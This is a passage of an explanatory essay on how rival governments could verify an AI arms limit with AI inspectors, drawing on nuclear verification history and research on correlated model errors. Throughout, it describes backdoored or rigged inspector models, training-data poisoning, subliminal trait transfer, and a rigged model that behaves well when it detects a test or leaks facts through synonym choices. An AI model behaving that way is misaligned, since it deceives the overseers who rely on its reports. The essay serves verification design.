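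A could still misuse the log by choosing close roundings in its own favor. Srivastava and colleagues think this would let A choose among a limited set of very similar models but not insert a backdoor of its choice, though they want more research on it.

| Method | Largest language model tested | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling the transcript | 1 billion weights | About 1.3% of the original computation, without retraining any intervals |
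| Exact repetition with a rounding log | 117 million weights | A takes 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as in ordinary training, B 1.3 to 1.7 times; the log takes about 20 MB per step |
| Cryptographic proof | None; an image model of 10 million weights | 22 minutes per step, against 6 seconds for exact repetition |

The cryptographic proof would hide A's data and weights from B, but proving a run of 18,000 steps would take about 275 days even for that tiny image model. The rounding log takes up 20 MB for each step of 512 tokens, so training on two trillion tokens would produce about 78 million gigabytes, and a larger model would need more. B uses fewer than one in ten million of the logged choices, so there may be a way to shrink the log. Verde, a 2025 system from the company Gensyn, needs no log because it makes different chips perform their additions in the same order.

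The computation for complete retraining need not be prohibitively expensive for B, which has only one inspector to check. Choi and colleagues dismiss retraining as a routine check because a government that retrained every model would have to spend as much on computing as all the developers together. *OLMo* (2024) reports training models of 7 billion weights on at least two trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful calculations a second and costs $3 an hour, repeating a two-trillion-token run would cost about $175,000. A model of 70 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens would cost about $13 million, which a government could easily afford if it had access to enough chips.

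### A flaw that is not in the source

B also has to decide whose software to use for the retraining, since A's could put the backdoor back in. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a similar attack in his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust". A compiler translates the source code that programmers write into instructions for the machine. Thompson explained how to make one that recognises the login program and adds a secret password while translating it.

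Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so Thompson also made the compiler recognise its own source code and add both tricks whenever it translated it. Once he had a working copy of this rigged compiler, he could delete the tricks from the source. The rigged compiler would translate the clean source into another rigged compiler, and nobody could find the flaw by reading the source.

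In 2005, David Wheeler published a test for hidden tricks in compilers, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose A publishes a compiler and its source code, and says it used that same compiler to translate the source. B first translates the source with an unrelated compiler. The result will differ from A's file because the two compilers translate differently, but it should behave as the source code specifies. B then uses this new compiler to translate the source again. If A's compiler is clean, it follows the same instructions as B's new compiler, so the second result should match A's file exactly. If A's compiler adds a hidden trick, the files will differ. The unrelated compiler doesn't have to be perfect, as long as it doesn't contain the same trick.

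B can apply the idea to training by writing its own software from A's published method and running it on its own chips. If the two sides have solved the rounding problem and B's weights match A's, a flaw in A's tools cannot explain the model's behavior unless B's tools have the same flaw.

The method fails when one of the tools is another AI, such as a rigged teacher model that writes training examples for the new one. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud et al., 2025) showed that a teacher can pass on a preference through text that looks innocent. A model with a preference for owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. This worked only when both models had started from the same weights, so B might prevent it by using an unrelated teacher. But a different teacher would write different examples, and the new weights would not match A's even if A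 had been honest. B would have to compare how the two models behave, which is a much less decisive test.

### What the leader would give away

A may refuse to share all this because openness gives B the technology as well as the evidence. B can use the weights to run the model for any purpose, including weapons research, and can learn from the data and code how to build the next model. Wiblin conceded that in many of the most important cases the parties would not be willing to hand over the data. Bucknall and colleagues list the same worry among the risks of cooperation, noting that a leading state may reject any project that helps a rival catch up.

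Publishing the model would help everyone else too, and A could not take it back. Shulman worries about dictatorships using advanced open models for propaganda, and about the models being used for bioterrorism.

Openness also makes the agreement easier to cheat on, because anyone with a copy of the inspector can practise deceiving it. Suppose only one forged set of electricity records in 100 would get past it. A cheating state could try 300 forgeries in private, with a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, and submit that one. A could do this with its own model anyway, but if it hands over the weights, B can too. Practice would help less if some of the records came from sealed meters or other sources that the cheat did not control.

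### Opening less

A could release the weights, data and training code of a smaller or older model that is much less capable than its best but still good enough to check records. The loss of ability may matter less than A expects. In the first example, B was 60% sure of compliance before the report. If a closed inspector is right 99% of the time when honest, but B is only 70% sure that it is honest, a report of compliance raises B's confidence to 83%. If an open inspector is right 90% of the time when honest, and B is 98% sure that it is honest, the same report raises B's confidence to 92%, which is enough for B to keep to the limit. But A could use its more capable closed model to produce forgeries that fool the smaller one, so the 90% accuracy might not last.

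In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Bucknall and colleagues explain that early versions were simple enough to describe without revealing sensitive facts about the weapons. A could likewise share a small inspector without revealing sensitive technology if it trained the inspector by widely known methods. The two sides could also start from Apertus, so that neither would have to disclose a model of its own. They would still have to search its training data, because anyone, including A, can put documents on the web in the hope that a developer will collect them.

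A could also keep its model secret while B checks it. Choi and colleagues suggest running their tests in a sealed centre of the kind described earlier, so that B would hold only hashes of the data and weights. For the model of 70 billion weights, sampling the transcript would take 100 chips about 24 days. Repeating the entire training would take 10,000 chips about 18 days, or up to a month with exact rounding.

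A may be more willing to let B's experts test the weights than read the code and data, because guards can stop them from leaving with 140 gigabytes of weights but not from remembering a clever training method. Scher and Thiergart suggest confidential computing, which could restrict the machines to programs that both sides had approved. One of those programs could be a small, fully open model that reads A's training data and reports suspicious documents. B could inspect and retrain this model at home beforehand, and A would lose little by sharing it. The two sides would still need to agree on how much of a flagged document B may see, because B cannot dismiss a false alarm without reading some of A's data.

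## Each side trains its own model and compares the answers

Each side could train its own model by the same published method, give both models the same records and compare the reports. A would not have to open its model, because B would have its own inspector. If both models report that A is complying, B is relying on the one it built. Outsiders who trust neither government can also see that two rivals got the same answer.

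### Agreement as a signal

Shulman made this argument to 80,000 Hours using political parties as his example. Computer scientists on the left and on the right each train a model to predict events accurately. Each side then uses the same techniques to find what its model represents as true, and publishes the answers. If the method works, both models give the same answers. Shulman compares this with geology. Religions have incompatible creation stories, but scientists of every religion agree about plate tectonics and roughly when the dinosaurs lived. Someone who knows no geology can still see that people with very different beliefs reached the same result.

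He calls the shared answer a Schelling point, a term from game theory for an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. A newspaper could print each interested party's claims, followed by the models' answers. Anyone who misquoted the answers would be easy to expose, because other people could run the models themselves.

The argument is convincing largely because the builders have opposed interests. Suppose an onlooker in a third country thinks A is equally likely to be complying or violating, and that each side's inspector has a 40% chance of being rigged. A's inspector, if rigged, always reports "compliant", and B's, if rigged, always reports "violation". An honest inspector is wrong 10% of the time. If the onlooker has only a "compliant" report from A's inspector, there is a 33% chance that the report is false. If B's inspector also reports "compliant",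 it can't be rigged, because a rigged one would have reported "violation". The chance that the reports are false then falls to about 5%.

This reasoning fails if A and B would both gain from the same lie. If both have broken the limit and want to hide it from their allies, their rigged inspectors will agree.

### What the argument assumes

The training method has to produce accurate, honest models. If it rewards answers that human raters find plausible, both models may learn the raters' prejudices and agree for that reason. Shulman would reward correct predictions instead, but he points out that the world has only one history to learn from. A model trained on the 2008 recession has also learned something about unemployment and health in the following years, so questions about those no longer test it independently. Test cases would be plentiful for predictions about careers, since there are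 millions of separate ones, but very scarce for predictions about broken arms agreements.

Each side must also control its own training. A fully open method helps because B can follow it without using any file from A. But A might still plant documents on the web or recruit one of B's developers.

The two models also need to make different mistakes and have similar ability.

### How much an agreed answer is worth

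If two honest models each answer 10% of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors are independent, both are right on 81% of questions and both are wrong on 1%. They therefore agree on 82% of questions, and about 1.2% (0.01 / 0.82) of the agreed answers are wrong.

Now suppose that when one model is wrong, the other is wrong 60% of the time. Both are wrong on 6% of questions and both are right on 86%, so an agreed answer is wrong in 0.06 / 0.92, or about 6.5%, of cases. A single model would be wrong 10% of the time, so the second model has removed only about a third of the risk. In general, if each model has error rate *e*, and *c* is the chance that one is wrong when the other is:

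P(wrong | agreed) = ec / [1 − 2e(1 − c)]

The 60% is close to what researchers have measured. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three competing American companies, chose the better of two answers to the same prompt. The models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical. For models that are wrong 10% of the time, a correlation of 0.56 makes *c* about 60%. By the paper's formula, the three models together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent models.

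The last two rows of the table apply the same arithmetic to their averages.

| Case | Each model wrong | Wrong when the other is wrong | Models agree | Agreed answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 10% | 10% | 82% | 1.2% |
| Shared errors | 10% | 60% | 92% | 6.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, general test | 8% | 60% | 94% | 5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, safety test | 29% | 72% | 84% | 25% |

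In the safety test, the models judged which of two answers people preferred when safety was at stake. They agreed most of the time, but a quarter of the answers they agreed on were wrong. On treaty questions that require judgement, such as whether a training run counts as "new", two inspectors who agree may be wrong at least as often.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied how often two models give the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both are wrong. On one leaderboard of 71 models, this happened 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the three wrong options. On a yes-or-no question, two wrong answers are always the same. The 60% in the example is a different quantity, the chance that the second model is wrong at all.

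Random choice is also a low baseline, because some wrong options attract almost every model. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore compares how often each pair of models chooses the same wrong option against how often other models choose it.

A model made by a different company in a different country may give B little extra independence. On the leaderboard that Kim and colleagues studied, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about two percentage points. Accuracy mattered more, and pairs of accurate models had the most similar errors. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model, from Google, and a Qwen model, from the Chinese company Alibaba, had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes.

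The problem seems to get worse as models improve. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its band. Mistakes overlapped more in the more capable bands, after allowing for accuracy. Question difficulty explained little of this increase.

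Adding more models helps less than one might hope, because models often make the same mistakes. On questions about Colombian law, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5%. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) also found that models from six developers tended to fail together, although the size of the effect depended on the grading method.

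The models' forecasts look even more alike. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 between GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Errors can be correlated without a shared misconception, because two perfect forecasters who both give an event a 70% chance will have identical errors whatever happens.

Mistakes in the answer key can also make models look more alike than they are, because the researcher records a shared error whenever both models are right and the key is wrong. If 4% of the key is wrong and two models each make independent errors on 4% of the questions, the measured correlation between their errors will be about 0.46, although the true correlation is zero. Hossain and colleagues found that wrong labels made little difference for their weaker judges, which were wrong more than a third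 of the time. The effect could be much larger for models that are wrong only 8% of the time, so the true correlation between the best models may be lower than 0.56.

The evidence is more encouraging for questions with many possible wrong answers. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) gave the same problems to three Chinese models and one American one. All four agreed on the same wrong answer on at most 4% of the problems in each mathematics test and 3% of graduate science questions, but on 14% of a broad test with up to ten options per question. These figures need some caution because Liu's models seem to have performed well below the level of those evaluated by NIST, the American standards institute. The panel's most common answer was right on only 37% of the science questions and 46% of the broad test, while the seven models NIST evaluated scored 71% to 87% and 86% to 90% on tests with the same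 names.

A and B can still use the idea if they ask the models for a number instead of a verdict. Suppose the models are both wrong on 6% of questions, as before, but give the same wrong number in only a tenth of those cases. When they agree on how many chips a site contains, they are wrong about 0.7% of the time. A and B can then use the numbers to work out whether A is within the limit.

### Where shared mistakes come from

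Most developers train on overlapping collections of web pages, books and code. If a falsehood is common there, separately trained models may all learn it. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) tested this with very small models trained on equal amounts of correct and false solutions. When all the false solutions followed one wrong rule, the models picked the correct solution in only 47% of comparisons, about what guessing would give. When the false solutions were split between two wrong rules, the figure rose to 79%. Together, the false solutions were still about as likely as before, but each one was less likely to beat the correct solution.

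If large models learn in a similar way, scattered mistakes on the web matter less than one false story told consistently, as government propaganda often is. If A publishes the same false account of its data centres in thousands of places, B's developers may collect it as training data, and B's honest inspector may repeat it.

Training on another model's output is a more direct source of shared errors. Developers often do this because it makes a model more capable cheaply, but the new model can pick up the old one's mistakes along with its skills. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen evidence that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had trained on its models' answers. OpenAI had a commercial interest in saying so, and DeepSeek later denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Even without intending to, any developer that trains on recent web pages will collect some text that other companies'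 models wrote.

Comparing errors can reveal an undisclosed relationship between models. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. If B's inspector shared A's errors to that degree, an onlooker should treat the two as a single source of evidence.

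Researchers have not established why the most capable models are so alike. One possible cause is the later stage of training, in which developers reward a model for preferred answers. Hossain and colleagues applied a common form of this training to three small models, and the correlation between their errors fell slightly, from 0.17 to 0.15. The experiment was brief, and large models receive much heavier training, so the result does not rule out an effect in them.

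### Political slant by country and company

On political questions, models from different builders may disagree because each reflects its builder's politics. *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators* (2024), a study led by a group at Ghent University in Belgium, asked popular models to describe well-known political figures in the six official languages of the United Nations. The moral judgements in the descriptions differed between models from different regions, and between languages for the same model. American models differed from one another on progressive values, and Chinese models divided into those aimed at an international audience and those aimed at a domestic one. The Belgian group had no obvious stake in which country's models looked better.

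In 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, compared DeepSeek's models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. On politically sensitive questions, DeepSeek's models gave "inaccurate and misleading" answers that echoed the Chinese Communist Party four times as often as the American models did, according to Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025). TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reports that DeepSeek's V3.1 model gave such answers 5% of the time in English and 12% in Chinese.

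South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* notes that CAISI described Chinese models as "adversary AI". President Trump's AI Action Plan had called for the government to test Chinese models for agreement with state narratives. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption, a conclusion that suits an American agency. The numbers may well be right, but the test looked for Chinese government narratives and not American ones. An American model could pass it while repeating Washington's narratives, so Beijing would want a test that looked for both.

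American models have also drawn complaints of bias at home. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, political scientists at Dartmouth and Stanford, had more than 10,000 Americans rate 24 models' answers to 30 political questions. They report that both Republicans and Democrats tended to see the answers as leaning left. The study measured readers' perceptions, so it does not show that the answers were false. But it suggests a problem for Shulman's two parties. If both trained on the same material, their models might share a slant, which the parties could mistake for the truth.

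An inspector can avoid some political bias by answering narrow questions about power use and chip counts. Politics could still influence how it interprets an ambiguous clause, or how much weight it gives official statistics relative to satellite images. Because the same model can answer differently in different languages, A and B should ask both inspectors every question in English and Chinese.

### Whether agreement persuades people

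Users of the social network X can ask Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, or a competing bot from Perplexity to check a post. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) studied more than 1.6 million such requests. The two bots gave the same rating to only about half of the posts that both checked. In about one case in seven, one bot called a claim true and the other called it false. Bots that disagree this often cannot yet provide the signal Shulman wants.

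The researchers also ran an experiment with about 1,600 Americans. Fact-checks from the bots improved the accuracy of people's beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. But Republicans and Democrats responded differently when they knew a fact-check came from Grok, which did not happen with Perplexity. Shulman had suggested that Musk's standing with Republicans might make them more willing to believe Grok, and this result fits his guess that the maker matters. It also means that a model one party trusts may be less persuasive to the other.

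A correct verdict doesn't always help people judge what is true. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna and colleagues (2024) showed people ChatGPT's verdicts on news headlines. ChatGPT identified 90% of the false headlines, but on average its verdicts did not significantly improve people's ability to tell true headlines from false ones. People believed true headlines less when ChatGPT wrongly called them false, and believed false headlines more when its verdict was uncertain.

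Longer arguments can have a larger effect. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with a model that answered their particular reasons. Their belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. A and B might therefore persuade more people by publishing the evidence behind an agreed verdict than by announcing the verdict alone.

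None of these three studies tested agreement between models from opposed builders or compared an American AI with a Chinese one. Researchers could test Shulman's idea by showing three groups of people the same finding and telling one group that it came from an American model, another that it came from a Chinese model, and the third that both models had reached it. If the third group is no more convinced than the others, agreement between models will be of little use for persuading the public.

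Shulman does not expect the models' answers to convince everyone. He told 80,000 Hours that the public often fails to notice a strong scientific consensus or to see that it is reliable, citing vaccines. But he thinks the political effect could be enormous if even 5% of voters took the answers seriously and changed their votes. An arms agreement may depend on even fewer people. The officials who decide whether B keeps to the limit can ask experts they trust to check B's own model.

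### What a disagreement can reveal

When two inspectors disagree on a yes-or-no question, at least one is wrong or lying, though the disagreement doesn't show which. In the example with shared errors, the inspectors would disagree on 8 questions out of 100, so human inspectors could investigate those 8 instead of all 100. They would still miss the 6 questions that both models got wrong, and A could hide one deliberate lie among the ordinary disagreements.

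A majority vote can discard correct answers. In the Colombian test, at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the majority was right on far fewer. If two AI inspectors give different answers about a data centre, sending someone to look at the building will probably settle the question better than asking 13 more models.

A third model is also a poor referee. Goel and colleagues found that models used as judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, and 67% of those from a Llama model, made by the American company Meta. But the Llama model did better on the multiple-choice version of the test, getting 51% right to the small Qwen model's 41%.

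The pattern of disagreements over many questions can reveal a bias. Suppose A's and B's inspectors disagree on 8% of neutral questions, such as those about a third country's power use. At that rate, B would expect about four disagreements on 50 questions about A's sites. If there were 12, and A's inspector gave the answer that favoured A each time, chance would be a poor explanation, because it would produce 12 or more disagreements less than once in a thousand such sets. A could reply that B's inspector was biased against A, and the count alone would not show which inspector was biased. The two sides could then test both inspectors on questions about A's sites whose answers they can check by visiting.

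### When the weaker side's model cannot keep up

If B is behind in AI, its inspector will make more mistakes, and those mistakes will cause most of the disagreements. For a sense of scale, the most advanced models that Hossain and colleagues tested as judges averaged 89% accuracy, and a group of small open-weight models averaged 66%. The two groups' errors were almost uncorrelated, with a coefficient of 0.07.

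Based on these averages, when a strong and a weak model agree, their answer would be wrong about 7% of the time, compared with 6% for two strong models. So B can still learn something from agreement. But the unequal pair would disagree on about 35% of questions, and the weak model would be the wrong one in more than four out of five of those cases. A would therefore know that B could hardly use a disagreement to accuse it of lying.

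If B's model cannot understand a question at all, even its agreement is no evidence that A's model is honest. Suppose A's model reports that a new training method does not count towards the limit, and B's model can only guess. B's model will agree half the time, whether or not A's model is telling the truth.

The gap may be much smaller for some tasks than for others. In NIST's evaluation, the seven models scored within about five percentage points of one another on the broad knowledge test, but from 17% to 74% on a test of cybersecurity skills. B's model might therefore read electricity bills as well as A's and still fail to detect tampering with the meters' software. B could negotiate for limits that its own model can check, even if they restrict A less precisely. For example, a cap on a site's total electricity use is easier to verify than a rule about training methods.

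B could also insist that both sides keep sealed copies of the records. A year later, B could give the same records to a better inspector and learn whether A's inspector had misled it. This might deter A from lying if B is likely to catch up soon, but a year could be long enough for A to gain what it wanted from breaking the limit. To get more from A's model before then, B would have to question it with its own weaker model.

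## Building one system together

A and B could build one inspector together instead of comparing two models of unequal ability. B would not have to match A's technology, because B's experts would watch each step of the work and could stop it. A would face a new risk, since B's people might also rig the model, or plant a flaw and blame A for it. There is no public record of rival governments building an AI system this way, but scientists from several countries have built instruments for nuclear inspections under similar terms.

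### What each side needs from a shared instrument

Suppose a country says that a sealed container holds plutonium from a dismantled warhead. An inspector could check with a radiation detector, but the full reading might also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Tolk (2007), in *Authentication and Certification Approaches for Information Barriers*, names the two assurances the parties want. Authentication assures the inspecting side that the reading is genuine: the equipment works as specified and nobody has tampered with it. Certification assures the host, whose material the inspectors are measuring, that the equipment gives away no secrets. (The word has nothing to do here with outside bodies that vouch for a system.)

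It is hard to provide both a genuine reading and protection against leaks. The host may suspect a hidden recorder if the inspectors bring the detector, but if the host supplies it, the inspectors may suspect a false reading. When an AI inspector reads records from both countries, A and B are each host and inspector at once, so each wants a genuine verdict on the other and no leaks from its own files.

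The usual solution is an information barrier, a set of devices and procedures that takes in the full measurement and releases only an agreed answer. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) designed one in the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. According to *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021), it had to check whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more of it than an agreed amount. It showed a green light for yes and a red light for no.

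*Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) explains how the box would keep the rest secret. Its program sits on memory chips that nobody can rewrite. It has no hard drive, and it holds its readings in memory that empties when the power goes off. A separate circuit cuts the power if anyone opens the box during a secret measurement. For tests on unclassified plutonium, the box has an open mode in which the inspectors see all the data. Simple switches outside the operators' control set the mode, perhaps according to the type of container. The measuring equipment receives no signal about the mode, so the inspectors can expect it to behave the same way in both.

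An AI inspector needs that last feature more than any other, because a rigged model would behave well when it detected a test. A model that reads A's electricity bills might be able to distinguish real bills from test ones, whereas a plutonium counter cannot distinguish a real container from a test one.

Although the box was simple, both prototypes that American experts built developed intermittent faults that appeared in secure mode but not in open mode. Finding the cause took a long time because the box gave diagnostic information only in open mode. Nobody had tampered with the prototypes, but rivals who saw the same pattern during a real inspection could easily have suspected sabotage. Langner and colleagues suggested adding a display of error codes that only the host could see, with a one-way link so that the host could not send anything back into the box.

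A one-word verdict would protect A and B from a leak that a written report allows. A rigged inspector that can choose between two synonyms at 50 places in its report can pass 50 yes-or-no facts about B's chip inventory to A. But even one-word answers leak information if A can keep asking questions. With 20 questions of the form "does B have more than this many chips?", A could find the exact number anywhere up to a million. The two sides would therefore have to agree on a fixed set of questions in advance. They should also release every verdict at a set hour, because the time an instrument takes can reveal information too. In Tolk's example, a short counting time suggests a stronger source of radiation.

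*Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, by Dong, published by Tsinghua University, points to a mathematical version of the barrier, a cryptographic proof that keeps a model's weights and data secret. But either kind of barrier makes it harder to dispute the verdict in good faith. If the inspector reports only "violation", B cannot show which meter reading the inspector misunderstood.

### What the nuclear projects built and left unsettled

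The three parties to the Trilateral Initiative had trouble deciding who should supply the box. If the IAEA supplied it, the United States and Russia would examine it by methods they would not disclose, and the IAEA would then have to check that they had not altered it. A host that disliked the box might refuse to say why, or might not give it back. According to Mayhew, the experts agreed that all three parties would have to design, manufacture, test and authenticate the equipment together, and keep doing so for as long as they used it.

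The two governments ended the project in 2002, before the experts could put this into practice. American and Russian laboratories continued on their own, and by 2010 they had demonstrated a prototype that satisfied Russian security officials. This is good evidence that a suspicious host can certify such equipment. It is much weaker evidence that the IAEA could authenticate it, because the agency, which was supposed to rely on the readings, would still have had to check the equipment for itself.

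*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) describes a cheaper instrument that the two countries had been developing since 2007. It runs on batteries, uses ordinary electronic parts and checks only whether plutonium is weapons-grade. The team tested it on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, changed the analysis to make it more accurate, and tested it again in 2014 on recognised standard samples. It worked in the laboratory, but it was still an open question what its result would prove about an unknown object in a working weapons plant.

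In a 2010 role-play, Norwegian inspectors visited a British site where the hosts had orders to protect secrets first and not to volunteer information. The hosts would not explain how the containers were built, so the inspectors could not judge whether somebody might fool the detector. They left with an incomplete picture of the building and no suitable plan for inspecting it. *Review of the U.S.-U.K. Warhead Monitored Dismantlement Exercise* (Hauck and Russell, 2016) describes a similar exercise in 2010 and 2011, in which two invented countries negotiated which instruments to use and then monitored the dismantling of a warhead. Norway, Britain and the United States are allies, so the players in both exercises had to act out their suspicion.

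In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, two rivals, the United States and the Soviet Union, measured each other's nuclear explosions. A treaty signed in 1974 had limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The two countries also disagreed about how to measure the explosions. The Americans preferred to bury a cable near the bomb, where the shock wave would crush it from one end, and to calculate the force of the explosion from how fast the cable shortened. The Soviets preferred to measure earth tremors from a distance. On 17 August, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September, American scientists measured a Soviet one near Semipalatinsk, in what is now Kazakhstan. The treaty came into force in 1990 with new rules that allowed both methods.

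Bucknall and colleagues credit the 1988 experiment with helping to advance arms control. A and B could copy it by using both sides' instruments to measure the computing power that a declared training run uses, first in A's data centre and then in B's. But the experiment did not test whether either side could fool the other's equipment, because each host chose its own explosion and had strong reasons to let the measurement succeed.

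### Seven stages and their vetoes

Building an AI inspector gives each side more chances to interfere than building a detector would. One workable division of the work is this:

| Stage | What both sides must see | What a veto does |
|---|---|---|
| Defining honesty | The rules and sample cases, in both languages | Stops the project from starting |
| Choosing data | Every document and who supplied it | Removes the document |
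| Writing the code | All source code, including the compiler's | Keeps the change out |
| Running the training | The machines, the logs and a hash of each checkpoint | Pauses the run, which can resume only from the last agreed checkpoint |
| Testing | Pass marks beforehand, all questions and answers afterwards | Sends the model back, with the evidence |
| Approving the weights | The final file and its hash | Leaves the two sides without an inspector |
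| Controlling updates | The changes, and test results for the old and new versions | Keeps the old version in use |

B earlier needed to be about 88% sure that the inspector was honest. If B treats the seven stages as separate chances for A to cheat, it must be about 98% sure of each stage to be 88% sure of the whole. At 97% each, it would be only 81% sure.

**Defining honesty.** An honest AI does not try to mislead, but neither government will accept the other's judgment of what a model was trying to do. In *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety*, Kimmel, a former American diplomat, recalls a 2015 promise by the United States and China not to support the theft of trade secrets "with the intent" of helping their companies. The agreement did not last, and Kimmel notes that neither side trusts the other to judge intent. A and B would do better to write several hundred sample dossiers together,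 each with the report an honest inspector should give. In one, all the declared sites would comply while the electricity records pointed to an undeclared site. Either side could still cheat at this stage without breaking a rule, by making sure no sample covers the evasion it is planning.

They also have to decide how sure the inspector must be before it reports a violation. If it wrongly accuses a compliant country 2% of the time and judges both countries every quarter, the chance of at least one false accusation within five years is 55%. A country that knows it is innocent may well conclude that the other side rigged the inspector.

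**Choosing data.** Tolk recommends buying parts for an instrument anonymously, so that an adversary does not know which ones to alter. The nearest equivalent for text is an archive of web pages that both sides already hold, collected before either had a reason to rig an inspector. It would contain nothing about recent chips, so A and B would have to add newer documents, and each would sign the ones it supplied. The signature proves who supplied a document but not who wrote it. B could arrange for A's experts to find a poisoned manual on the web, wait until they submitted it, and then announce that it was poisoned. B could also use its veto to remove every document that explains the concealment method it plans to use.

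A's best model could write good training examples, but both sides have reasons to refuse them. B would fear that a preference for A might pass from that model to the inspector. A would fear that B was using the examples to copy the model. Lim and Kok report that in September 2026 three American agencies accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" to take the output of American models, and that China called the accusation groundless.

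**Writing the code.** The British and Norwegian engineers wrote their instrument's software twice to learn which version was easier to authenticate. One version was in Ada, which people can read fairly easily, and the other was in assembly code, which is much closer to what the processor executes. A and B could each write the whole training program from the same written method, then train a small model with each version. If the weights match, any hidden trick must be in both programs.

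Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could use joint work on verification tools to insert a backdoor that lets it fake compliance later. They suggest developing the tools in public and paying people who find flaws. This should catch many accidental flaws, but it is less certain to catch skilled sabotage, because an intelligence agency can pay more for silence than the project pays for disclosure. Every serious bug will also look suspicious, because the project's records will show who wrote the faulty line but not whether they did it deliberately.

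The training could run in the neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues describe, with guards from both sides. Neither country should choose the random seed. Instead, each can publish the fingerprint of a secret number, then both can reveal their numbers and use the sum as the seed. Whoever reveals second knows the seed first and might refuse to continue, so the rules need to penalise refusal.

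A party that can veto training can also use the veto to pick a favourable outcome. Suppose one run in 20 produces a model that is slightly lenient towards A. If A could blame faulty hardware and demand a fresh start nine times, it would have a 40% chance of seeing such a model among the ten runs. A paused run should therefore resume from the last agreed checkpoint with the same seed. An automatic power cut like the one in the plutonium box would also let a side that wanted to delay the project set off the alarm on purpose and destroy days of training, rather than a single measurement.

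**Testing.** Tolk says that performance tests will not detect what he calls a hidden switch, which makes a device work correctly in tests and give altered results in real use. The testers also cannot use fully realistic material. The plutonium box had to be tested on unclassified samples that might be quite unlike the contents of a warhead, and A and B have no agreed set of records from a country that is secretly breaking the limit. Langner and colleagues described a tool that imitates the electrical pulses of a detector, so that an inspector can test the box without depending on samples from the host. Invented electricity records would allow the same kind of test for an AI inspector.

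If a test exposes an ordinary weakness, the engineers will want to fix it, as the British and Norwegian team did after Dounreay. But the fix could contain a backdoor, so both sides would have to repeat all their tests, not just the one the model failed.

**Approving the weights.** When both sides are satisfied, each signs the hash. A refusal causes the same problem as when a host rejects a detector without explanation. The rules could require B to put its reasons in a sealed file before the two sides discuss them, which would at least prevent B from inventing reasons afterwards.

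People who have worked together for years may also approve too easily. Norway and the United Kingdom warn that inspectors can confuse trust in the other party with confidence in their own ability to catch it cheating. B might therefore leave the final decision to experts who took no part in development and have no friends on A's team.

Tolk recommends taking randomly chosen nuclear instruments apart, but nobody can do this to an instrument once it has measured something secret. An AI model has an advantage here because its weights do not change when it reads A's records. B can therefore keep studying an unused copy with the same hash for as long as the agreement lasts.

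The AI inspector will need updates as chips and training methods change. If either side can block an update and the old version stays in use, a side that has discovered a weakness in the old version can preserve that weakness by vetoing the fix. If the inspector stops work until both sides agree, a side that wants to escape inspection can demand changes that the other will never accept. A compromise would keep the old version running for a fixed period, perhaps six months, while human inspectors cover the disputed subject.

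### Proposals for working together

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose a far larger joint project than an inspector. They want the two governments to merge a leading American developer and a leading Chinese one, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into the best AI laboratory in the world. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so a country that is ahead could end the race by sharing its best model, but the other country would suspect it of withholding a better one. Goldstein and Salib argue that neither country could fall behind if both owned the best laboratory.

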